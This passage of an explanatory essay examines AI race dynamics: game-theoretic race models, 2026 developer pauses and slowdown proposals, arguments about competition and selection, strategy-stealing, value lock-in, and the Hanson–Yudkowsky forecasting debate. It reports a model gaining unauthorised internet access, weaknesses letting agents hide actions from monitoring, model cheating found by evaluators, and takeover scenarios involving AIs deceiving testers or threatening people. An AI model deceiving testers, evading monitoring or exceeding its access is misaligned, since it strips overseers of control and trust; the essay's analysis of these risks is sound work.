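Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. But extra teams can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

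Knowledge increases the risk because a team that knows it is weak must take chances to win, and two teams that know they are close push each other to take more. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader far ahead can be completely safe, while one barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

An enmity of 1 is an extreme assumption if the disaster is human extinction, since few executives would consider a competitor's success equally bad. At *e* = 0.1, two teams that know each other's capability face a risk of about 10%, which is still appalling. The highest risks in the table arise only if developers are intensely hostile to each other or expect to survive the disaster.

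### When safety rules help

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Careless developers work *v* times as fast as careful ones but lose all their gains with probability *p*. When the final prize is close and far larger than any earnings along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds.

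If everyone is careless, they all finish *v* times as fast but keep their gains only with probability 1 − *p*. This is better for them than universal care if *v*(1 − *p*) is above 1. But a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one and shares it with another careless one. If half its rivals are careful, it expects three quarters of a prize before allowing for speed and setbacks, against one quarter for a careful developer. Carelessness therefore spreads whenever 3*v*(1 − *p*) is above 1. If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the results are:

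| Chance of a setback, *p* | Better for developers as a group | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness | Slows useful progress |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness | Makes developers better off |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | Little change |

At 60%, for example, if all developers are careless, they earn only 60% of what they would if all were careful. Yet when half its rivals are careful, a careless developer earns 1.8 times as much as a careful one.

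Han and colleagues conclude that blindly imposing rules can do harm, and the first row shows how. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. A company's shareholders might reasonably accept a 30% chance of ruin that would be a terrible gamble for people who own no shares. The result is therefore a stronger argument against strict rules for ordinary products than against strict rules for systems whose failure could injure outsiders.

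The length of the race matters too. If the final prize is far away, developers care more about what they earn in each round, and careful strategies usually do better. Developers can also copy a rival's last move, so a careless rival soon loses its advantage and carelessness becomes less profitable. A short race leaves little time for this, so a sharp takeoff would weaken one of the main ways competitors could restrain each other without a regulator.

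### Whether a worse disaster deters racing

Investors usually wait longer when a mistake would cost more. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players go ahead no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because the winner gains so much and the damage falls on everyone. The paper calls this a "fatalistic equilibrium".

Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth 1, each would lose 1,000 in a disaster, and whichever deploys first has a 10% chance of causing one. A country that is certain its rival will deploy expects to lose 100 whether it races or waits, so it may as well try to win the prize. Making the disaster ten times worse would raise the expected loss equally in both cases, so the country's choice would stay the same. But if waiting creates even a 2% chance that the rival will wait too, it reduces the expected loss by 2, which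 is more than the prize is worth.

The conclusion therefore depends on each side believing that it cannot influence the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could instead drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the view that a country, usually the United States, should make speed its main aim in AI. That view assumes that somebody else is racing or soon will be. If two governments act on this assumption, each gives the other evidence for it.

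These models also assume that safety measures put a developer at a disadvantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks they can help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then usually take more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that by trying to lead, Anthropic also encourages others to race to superintelligence. Competition for employees could plausibly persuade a company to copy a practice that is easy to adopt, but it is much less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead.

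### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. The new version, 3.0, dropped an unconditional pledge to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team behaves similarly in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

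In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

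- AI companies give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Binding agreements between companies need somebody to check them, and evaluators could do this. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge about rivals increases the risk, but the teams cannot make binding agreements, so the result may not apply to evaluators who check them. Evaluators could also report on a company's precautions without revealing how capable its models are.

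The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and the United States arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But eleven weeks after the essay, there were no new laws or real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

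Competition law is one obstacle to a joint slowdown. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that rivals who agree among themselves to slow down might be guilty of forming a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei now wants Congress to require one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls this "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of new rules better than start-ups.

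The companies might also profit from a slowdown because each new generation of AI models costs more to develop. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation of regulatory capture because, he says, capture normally happens slowly and behind closed doors. A financial motive makes the companies' warnings weaker evidence of danger, but it does not solve the problem described in models of races between developers. A company could sincerely want to slow down, expect to profit if everyone did, and still refuse to go first.

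### Whether the pauses held

Developers have sometimes slowed down on their own. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained unauthorised access to the internet. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to Reuters.

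The September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, fixed the faults they found and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

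In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, while smaller-scale research continued.

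The Tech Trenches blog article *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and it released new models in November. The delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic decides when the delay ends, and customers may notice no difference in the meantime.

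Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much time such measures would gain. His median estimates, which he calls highly uncertain, are small:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, but research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, throughout takeoff | 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated |
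| A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | 2 months before AI research is fully automated |

These pauses don't really refute the race models, because the models allow a leader to use some of its lead for safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Pauses of 11 days or six weeks fit within those margins. Anthropic gave up the most when it held back Mythos from February to June, which Amodei said probably used up much of a lead of several months. A company that kept its safeguards after a less careful rival had overtaken it would be better evidence against the models.

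### Time to adapt or a halt before a threshold

People who fear a gradual loss of control mainly want time for institutions to adapt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy's view that his brother's advisers would have chosen a much riskier course in the Cuban Missile Crisis if they had had to decide within 24 hours. It recommends preparing new institutions before AI progress accelerates, and building AI tools to help people make decisions and agreements. A few extra months would help with these preparations, though new laws could take years.

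People who expect a sudden loss of control want developers to stop before they build an AI that nobody can correct. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. If China refused a deal, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

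Amodei rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose limiting how much more intelligent AI may become than people, and raising the limit as developers prove their safeguards. One measure they suggest is how accurately a model predicts text, but laboratories calculate this differently, so they would need to agree on a test before applying a common limit.

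The two aims also require different levels of cooperation. Suppose nine of ten equally large developers slow down for a year and the tenth does not. If AI is gradually replacing people, society still gains time, at least until the tenth developer takes the others' customers. If the danger is one unstoppable system, the tenth may build it on the original date, in which case the slowdown would have achieved little except ensuring that the least cooperative developer built it first.

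### Whether incentives make full automation inevitable

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents, argued in 2025 that full automation of the economy is inevitable. It claimed that inventors mostly discover what existing knowledge has made possible, which is why several people often make the same invention independently. It also argued that a technology that can do all human work would be so valuable that anyone who refused to use it would fall behind those who adopted it. In its view, governments and companies might influence the details of automation but could not prevent it.

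Independent invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal changes little, but weaker evidence that rules applying to every inventor would change little. The argument also does not establish when automation will arrive. If automation is certain but could come in ten years or forty, people could use the extra thirty years to improve alignment and decide who will own the machines.

OpenAI has softened its goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in June 2026 the company's leaders spoke instead of people and machines working in "tandem". They also called for an international body that could slow development. This shows that a leading developer does not consider every step towards automation settled, though a company can change its stated goals much more easily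 than its products.

Past efforts to restrain technologies are a better test of whether a race can be slowed. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, yet nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out nearly all use of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Both were easier cases than AI, because few people wanted cloned children and manufacturers found substitutes for the gases. Bans can also fail when compliance isn't verified. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

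Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they give a country enormous power. Only nine countries have them, although many more could build them. Treaties, alliances and inspections helped limit their spread, and inspectors could track uranium and reactors much as they might track AI chips. The leading countries still raced, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s before falling to roughly 12,000. Rivals can therefore reverse a race even when the technology is valuable, but this reversal took decades.

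## Whether competition can be ended, and whether it should be

An agreement that slowed AI development for decades would still leave the countries and companies that signed it competing for money, territory and influence. Some writers think any such competition ends badly if it lasts long enough. They argue that when independent agents compete, those that spread best will end up with nearly everything, and anything people value will gradually disappear unless it helps agents spread. The argument applies to human descendants as well as to AI, though AI could make the process much faster.

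### What competition could wear away

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines rats that reach an island full of food. They have time to make art until there are as many of them as the island can feed. From then on, rats that give up art to look for food leave slightly more young, and after enough generations no rat makes art. Any group that tried to bring art back would die out.

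Alexander names four things that have kept people out of this position: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and the ability to coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three and doubts that coordination will keep up. For instance, human populations grow slowly, partly because pregnancy takes nine months, but a computer can copy a program in minutes. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger but the number of AIs doubled every month, the extra resources per AI would be gone after ten months.

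*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would be enough to change the outcome. If being 95% selfish means valuing a stranger's dollar at five cents, this would often help, because a person would pay $100 to give $10 each to a thousand strangers. But it would not help the two rival companies that cannot afford to switch off their AI, because each would have to care about the other's profit about 86% as much as its own. Generous people would also end up $100 poorer than selfish ones, so the reply answers the argument from selection only if they use their generosity to restrain the selfish, for example by paying for police.

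Bostrom described the worst outcome of competition. In his 2004 paper on human evolution, he suggested that minds running on computers might hand their work to specialised modules, which would be more efficient than a whole person who also enjoys friendship, music and jokes. In *Superintelligence*, he imagined this process ending in a society with great wealth and advanced technology but no conscious beings to enjoy them. The argument works even if the modules aren't hostile. It assumes only that they are more efficient and that efficient work doesn't require consciousness. Nobody knows whether the second assumption is true.

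### Burning the cosmic commons

The most precise version of the argument concerns space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who land at a star, build up resources and launch many small craft, or "seeds", towards other stars. He assumed that the colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony decides for itself, that whoever reaches a star first keeps it, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

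If there are plenty of free stars, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*).

Here *R* is the amount of resources the colony can put into seeds, *C* is the amount each seed requires, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the front, *G* has to be 1. If it were 2, some colonies could launch earlier with half the resources, found one new colony each, and pull ahead of everyone else. Selection therefore favors colonies that give up any surplus to launch earlier.

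The losses would be enormous, since only one seed from an average frontier colony would succeed. Colonies would also devote many resources to protecting their seeds. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, making seeds twice as hard to destroy raises survival to one in a million, and doubling that hardness again raises it to one in a thousand.

Hanson expected colonists who fell behind to hurry after the front instead of settling down, leaving large quiet regions with vast unused resources. He pointed out that this would explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. That absence is weak evidence for the model, because a universe with no other civilisations would look just as quiet.

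Hanson (2003) used the same reasoning against Robert Bradbury's suggestion that advanced life would naturally come to prefer staying hidden and not spreading. He replied that without unified control over the universe, nobody can take over from evolution in the long run, and the preferences that survive will be those that produce the most descendants. This is correct if the competition has no end and no rules, and much of the later argument is about whether that must be the case.

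### Competitors who wait

Carl Shulman answered Hanson in 2012 by comparing two civilisations that start colonising space at the same time. One wants to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, while the other wants only to expand. He argued that the first can behave like the second until it has claimed the most distant galaxies it can reach, and only then use them for what it values. Its craft would need an extra instruction to change behaviour later, which he guessed might slow them by a trillionth, leaving them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years.

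Hanson accepted that this could work for competitors who started with a large part of the frontier, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a machine is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience. Digital copies can also check one another for errors, so the instruction need not mutate.

The plan works only if competition eventually ends. In Shulman's scenario, competition for new galaxies would end because the expansion of the universe is carrying most galaxies out of reach. Companies and governments on Earth have no such end point, so a company that puts off serving people until it is safe from its rivals may put it off forever. Even in space, the patient civilisation would have to defend its galaxies after it stopped competing for new ones.

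The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's many short hops with long-range settlement, which takes few generations and might therefore favour different strategies. Crossing a billion light years in ten-light-year hops would take 100 million generations. A lineage that multiplied only 0.001% faster per generation would double relative to its rivals every 69,000 generations, giving it ample time to take over. If ships flew directly from their home galaxy to their final destinations, the same advantage would make no noticeable difference.

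### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) makes a related argument about influence over the future. Suppose AIs with unwanted aims control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could then form 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AIs. If each group does whatever the AIs do to gain influence, it should end up with as much influence as they do, by symmetry. People would then keep 99% of the influence over the future.

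This assumes that for any strategy the AIs could use, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one. The people need not have decided what they ultimately want, because money and computing power are useful for almost anything. Christiano thought the assumption was not strictly true but close enough to be a useful starting point, and he listed eleven ways it might fail. The main ones are:

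| What breaks the symmetry | Why people could not simply copy the AIs |
|---|---|
| Alignment is unsolved | More capable AI serves the unwanted aims but not people's own |
| People are fragile | AIs can threaten to release a plague or ruin farmland |
| People can change their minds | Manipulating a person redirects every AI that obeys that person |
| Some values are easier to spread | A simple ideology may persuade more people than a complicated one |
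| Threats favour the ruthless | A 1% minority can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half |
| Some agents do not fear disaster | They can use risky technologies that others avoid |
| Some aims are easier to combine | AIs with explicit goals may merge their efforts while people argue |
| People also live for the present | They spend resources on things other than future influence |

The last row alone could matter a lot. If the AIs invest everything they have in future influence and people invest a tenth, the AIs' share of total investment is about 9% instead of 1%. Christiano regarded this as a one-off advantage that a majority could partly undo by taxing savers. He considered the failure of alignment the most important row.

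Wei Dai, a frequent critic of such proposals, objected in the comments that people may be unable to copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will lose to one that does not. Christiano answered that a user could want an AI to gather resources and keep them under the user's control, and leave the strategy to the AI.

That answer preserves the symmetry, but people lose some oversight. If rivals gain an advantage by letting AI run their companies unsupervised, people who copy them must do the same. They would keep their 99% only if they could hand over the decisions and still get the proceeds back. Strategy-stealing is therefore a good reply to the claim that kind values must lose a fair competition, but only a partial reply to the argument from economic handover, which is that people may be unable to take back what they delegate.

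It also doesn't reduce what everyone loses by competing. If all 100 groups spend half their resources on weapons, people still hold 99% of what is left, but everyone has lost half. Christiano noted that when a minority tries to do something harmful, a large majority can stop it instead of copying it.

### Stopping selection

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they mostly compete. If our descendants coordinated no better than that, selection would determine what they were like. A singleton, such as a dictator, a world government or a dominant AI, could prevent this without running everything, as long as it stopped anyone from gaining by spreading at the expense of what it protects.

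The few attempts to fix a society's values forever have not lasted. Rulers die, officials disobey, and later generations reinterpret what the founders wrote. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the intellectual work that people do, could remove these obstacles. They concluded that building institutions that competently pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, would become technically feasible. The philosopher William MacAskill, in his 2025 work on path-dependence, likewise thought that choices made this century could have lasting effects. He noted that death has so far limited how long any one person's values stay in power, but digital minds need not die.

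Storing the goals accurately is easier than keeping their interpretation fixed. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a particular digit wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in a hundred million. But an AI could still interpret the unchanged text in a new way, as courts do with constitutions. Finnveden and his co-authors suggested that an institution could ask preserved minds what they had meant, which would help as long as nobody controlled which questions they heard.

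Keeping the institution in power is harder. An arrangement with a 1% chance of collapsing each century would have only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. For a 90% chance of surviving a million years, the risk would have to be below about one in 95,000 per century. No human institution has lasted nearly long enough to demonstrate a risk that low. The case for very long lock-in depends on AI being much more reliable than people and on no outside rivals remaining.

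Rivals outside an agreement could undo it by growing faster than its members. If the members hold 99% of the world's resources and grow by 3% a year, an outsider that starts with the other 1% and grows by 4% a year will match them after about 475 years. If the outsider grows by 10% a year, it will match them after about 70 years. The members could prevent this by forcing the outsider to join while it is still small, or by dropping their own restrictions and growing as fast. So an agreement has to cover nearly everyone or include a way to deal with outsiders.

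In space, the time to do this would be before the ships leave. Hanson assumed that nobody could enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, partly because craft travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light are hard to police. But governments could inspect them at launch. If every launching power had agreed beforehand who would own which stars, and built that agreement into its craft, arriving first would bring no extra territory, and they would have much less reason to burn resources for speed. A single secret launch by someone with other plans could spoil this, so again somebody would need the power to prevent it.

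### What a single authority could get wrong

Alexander wanted an AI that shares human values to rule everything, because he thought any society protected from competition would eventually fall if a competitor remained outside it. He first considered a king, who has already won and so doesn't need to sacrifice anything to win. Real kings still depend on soldiers and officials, but an AI that controlled its own army and power stations could come much closer to ruling without having to compete. Because it wouldn't depend on people, nobody could remove it if its values turned out to be wrong.

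This could happen even if its rulers meant well. If the governments of 1600 had been able to make their values permanent, most would have preserved religious persecution and the subjection of women, and many of their members would have sincerely believed they were protecting what was good. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to make no comparable mistakes.

Dividing power among independent authorities reduces the risk that the whole world is governed badly. If each authority has a 70% chance of governing well, a single world authority leaves a 30% chance of that outcome. With ten independent authorities, each governing a tenth of the world, the expected share governed well is still 70%, but the chance that all ten govern badly is only about six in a million. This protection is weaker if all ten rely on similar AI with the same fault. It also lasts only as long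 as the well-governed regions can withstand competition from the others, which they cannot do if the argument from competition is right.

There are intermediate positions, though they don't remove either side of this dilemma. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Agreements to share power also have to come early. Two equally matched rivals who don't know which of them will win may both prefer a guaranteed half to a gamble on everything, but once one has won, it has little reason to offer the other anything.

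An agreement of this kind could ban a few ways of competing, such as unlicensed self-copying or seizing territory by force, and leave people free to change everything else. It would protect less against slow selection but give people a chance to correct mistakes. Whether that is a good trade depends on how quickly selection works. At human speeds, it has usually been slow enough for reformers to act in time, but they might be too late with AI generations lasting hours.

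### Hanson's case for letting values change

Hanson's model gives a bleak picture of the frontier, but he doubts that people should try to control what their successors value. No generation has ever had this control. Farmers did not live by the values of the foragers they descended from, and people in rich countries today would horrify most of their ancestors. He counts AIs as descendants too, because people make them and they inherit much of human culture, and he would extend the same tolerance to them.

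He also thinks preventing change could do more harm than the change itself. An authority that kept values fixed would have to watch everyone, human or machine, who might develop new ones, and suppress those who succeeded. Competition also lets countries see the results of another country's foolish policy and avoid it, whereas a world with only one policy would have nothing to compare it with. If a singleton protected a maladaptive culture, it would make the loss of adaptability that already worries him permanent.

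The historical part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Earlier generations gave up control of the future because they had no way to keep it, so their example does not show that giving it up was wise. Christiano thought there was a good chance that within 60 years machines would make most decisions, which would make handing control to the next generation optional for the first time.

Even so, he worried much less about losing influence to later human generations than about losing it in other ways. His own values came from many generations that each gave way to the next, he could easily have been born later, and later people may be wiser. He was much less sure when to extend the same sympathy to AI. He also distinguished between ways of changing people's minds, and would not conclude that people had become wiser if a computer searched through every possible argument until it found one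 that persuaded them to make the universe as complicated as possible.

That distinction matters for Hanson's comparison. Values have often changed because people found good reasons to change them, and often because one group conquered or outnumbered its neighbours. A person can welcome the first kind of change and still want to limit the second, whether the successors are human or artificial.

Hanson sees no reason to care about clock time itself, but the speed of change affects who has to live with the result. If values shift completely over 400 years, someone who lives for 80 years sees about a fifth of the change, and the rest happens to people who grew up with it. If the same shift takes ten years, almost everyone alive at the start will live to the end of it, in a society that may have no place for them. A faster shift also leaves less time to notice which changes were mistakes.

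AIs also differ from human descendants in that nobody knows whether they will have experiences that matter. We can be nearly certain that human descendants will feel joy and pain, however odd their opinions. Bostrom's empty society illustrates what would be lost if our successors felt nothing. If AIs do have experiences, that strengthens Hanson's case for treating them as descendants, but competition does not ensure that their lives would be good. On the frontier Hanson describes, nearly all the seed craft die on the way. If they were conscious and suffered when they failed, the result could be worse than an empty universe.

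People alive during the change also have claims. Parents expect their children to replace them, but not to take their homes and food while they still need them. People can likewise accept that remote descendants will have different values without accepting that they may lose their own homes and food. Protecting them also requires much less than a permanent singleton. A settlement that protected the property, income and safety of everyone now living would have to last about a century. With a 1% risk of collapse in each decade, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting that long.

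## How the two camps reason and how their predictions have fared

An outside view is a forecast based on similar past cases, while an inside view is a forecast based on a causal model of the case at hand. A family that wants to know when its new kitchen will be ready could ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took, or add up the time needed for plumbing, wiring and tiling. The neighbours' experience is usually the better guide, because plans leave out unforeseen delays. Hanson mostly takes an outside view of AI, and Yudkowsky mostly takes an inside view.

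### Will one project pull far ahead?

In the 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky each applied his method to this question. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools in secret, using each tool to improve the others, until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Many sets of tools have improved one another, but he could not recall a small team suddenly gaining power this way.

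His answer depends on which cases count. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of an outcome as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2) if it has happened *k* times in *n* cases. With an invented figure for the number of inventions, it gives:

| Past cases | Times one party took over | Estimated chance next time |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Farming, industry, the first life and the first humans | 2 of 4 | 50% |
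| 1,000 important inventions | 0 of 1,000 | 0.1% |

Yudkowsky wanted to count the first life and human brains as precedents for AI. Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, but thought later winners had gained less. Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". One side says AI will be slow because the Industrial Revolution was slow, and the other says it will be fast because nuclear bombs went from impossible to city-destroying in a day.

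An inside view requires knowing what lets a competitor pull ahead. Hanson listed more than a dozen factors, including whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones, and how easily rivals can copy. Yudkowsky accepted them all and added how quickly a competitor's output improves its next effort. But the list has no weights, so two people can agree on every factor and still disagree about the result.

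A causal story can also sound convincing even if nobody has checked its steps. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 essay, quotes Hanson's list of what a sudden takeover requires. One project must keep its key innovation from rivals, and its AI must be far more capable than people in most areas, coordinate its own vast operations, pursue its own goals and get past its owners' tests. If these five conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all five holding would be only about 3%.

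The essay replies that a superintelligent AI could easily coordinate itself and would not need its rivals' economy. If the AI had a 50% chance of becoming that capable, and each of the other four conditions then had a 90% chance of being met, the combined probability would be 33%. The estimates differ tenfold mainly because they treat the dependence between the conditions differently. No past case shows which estimate is more accurate.

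### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky did not reject outside views altogether. In a post of November 2008 called "The Weak Inside View", he matched three methods to three kinds of problem:

- **Precise calculation** works when people understand every part well, as with the path of a moon rocket before its launch.
- **Past cases** work best when many similar projects exist and planners tend to be too optimistic.
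- **A weak inside view** is the best available method when the underlying causes change. It supports only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments point heavily one way.

Yudkowsky therefore forecast faster progress without giving a rate. He had been surprised when Hanson suggested checking his theory against past growth rates, because it had never occurred to him that the theory should predict numbers.

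His caution is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Yudkowsky himself struggled to think of a historical case in which such reasoning had predicted better than trend lines. The method has no track record, though it may still be right for AI.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* defends causal reasoning with another example. Past changes in economic growth are irrelevant to whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, and one has to know something about bombs to see why. This is a good argument against applying a trend without a reason. However, a commenter objects that the essay offers no other basis for estimating rates and appeals only to uncertainty.

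The same disagreement arose again over timelines based on biology. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the computation in a human brain, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. Her median estimate for when developers could afford it was about 2050. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation too differently for this method to work. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when AI will arrive from the year when computers could first draw 20 watts.

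This is a strong objection to the date, but Yudkowsky offered no better way to estimate one. Developers have since improved AI largely by using more computing power, so Cotra was right to take it into account, even if we can learn little from biology about how much is enough.

### Predicting traits without dates

Evolutionary arguments use a third method, which predicts traits from general conditions. A doctor can predict that heavy use of an antibiotic will make resistant bacteria more common without knowing which mutation will appear, or when. Hendrycks likewise predicts traits such as deception from conditions such as competition and inheritance, without needing a class of past AI transitions or a detailed model of how an AI works.

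The prediction can hold even if technology changes a lot, but a forecaster who gives no rate can always explain a failed prediction by saying that selection needs more time. A fair test has to state the conditions, the trait and a comparison in advance. The simulated market that charged language models for every word comes close to such a test because it had a control group without selection. However, it tested short-term effects on arithmetic, not the long-term character of AI.

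Hendrycks's 2023 predictions look accurate so far. He expected companies to give AI more complex work, and Anthropic's index of research led by Claude rose steeply in 2026. He also expected AIs to deceive their testers, which fits the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

His correct prediction of deception is weaker evidence for his theory than it seems, because Yudkowsky and Soares expected deception too, and because training can reward cheating within a single model without any competition between lineages. Delegation is more distinctive evidence for the growth-and-selection view, since its supporters expect people to hand decisions to AI well before any AI can seize them.

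### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Hanson guessed that brain emulation, copying a particular human brain into software, would produce human-level machines before programmers did. He expected it to take about two to six decades, so the period he named only begins in 2028. But he was almost certainly wrong that emulation would come first. The complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Meanwhile, AI trained on text can do much of a programmer's work.

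He did better on what makes a machine intelligent. Hanson thought that accumulated knowledge mattered more than a new architecture, and he admired Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand since 1984. Hanson was right that knowledge is important, since language models depend on enormous amounts of it. But he was wrong about how machines would acquire it. They learn it from text with a general method, which became much easier with the transformer, an architecture invented in 2017.

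Hanson also expected many AI projects to trade components and share improvements. Developers do share datasets, software and open-weight models, and they copy each other's published methods. But the leading companies keep their best models private and train each one mostly as a single system, so the industry is still far from a market in interchangeable AI components.

Yudkowsky expected that a small team with a crucial insight could build an AI that improved itself and outpaced everyone else. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars on computing. A team of eight researchers did introduce the transformer, but they published it and their employer's rivals soon built on it, so the gains spread, as Hanson would have expected.

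In 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He took this as a sign that reality could be even more extreme than his view. This speed counts against anyone who expected slow progress, but it also counts against Yudkowsky's account of what would cause rapid progress, because people achieved it with more data and computers, before AI could redesign itself.

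Their main disagreement remains open. Hanson put the chance of one AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. Even if both estimates had been for the period up to 2026, the lack of a takeover would only slightly favour Hanson, because he would have given that outcome a chance of about 99% and Yudkowsky about 90%. Hanson's forecast of faster economic growth is also untested, and he has made it less dramatic. In 2008 he expected a transition of at most a few years, leading to an economy that doubled in a week to a month. By 2023 he expected a transition of roughly a decade and a doubling time of a few months or less.

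### The Olympiad forecasts

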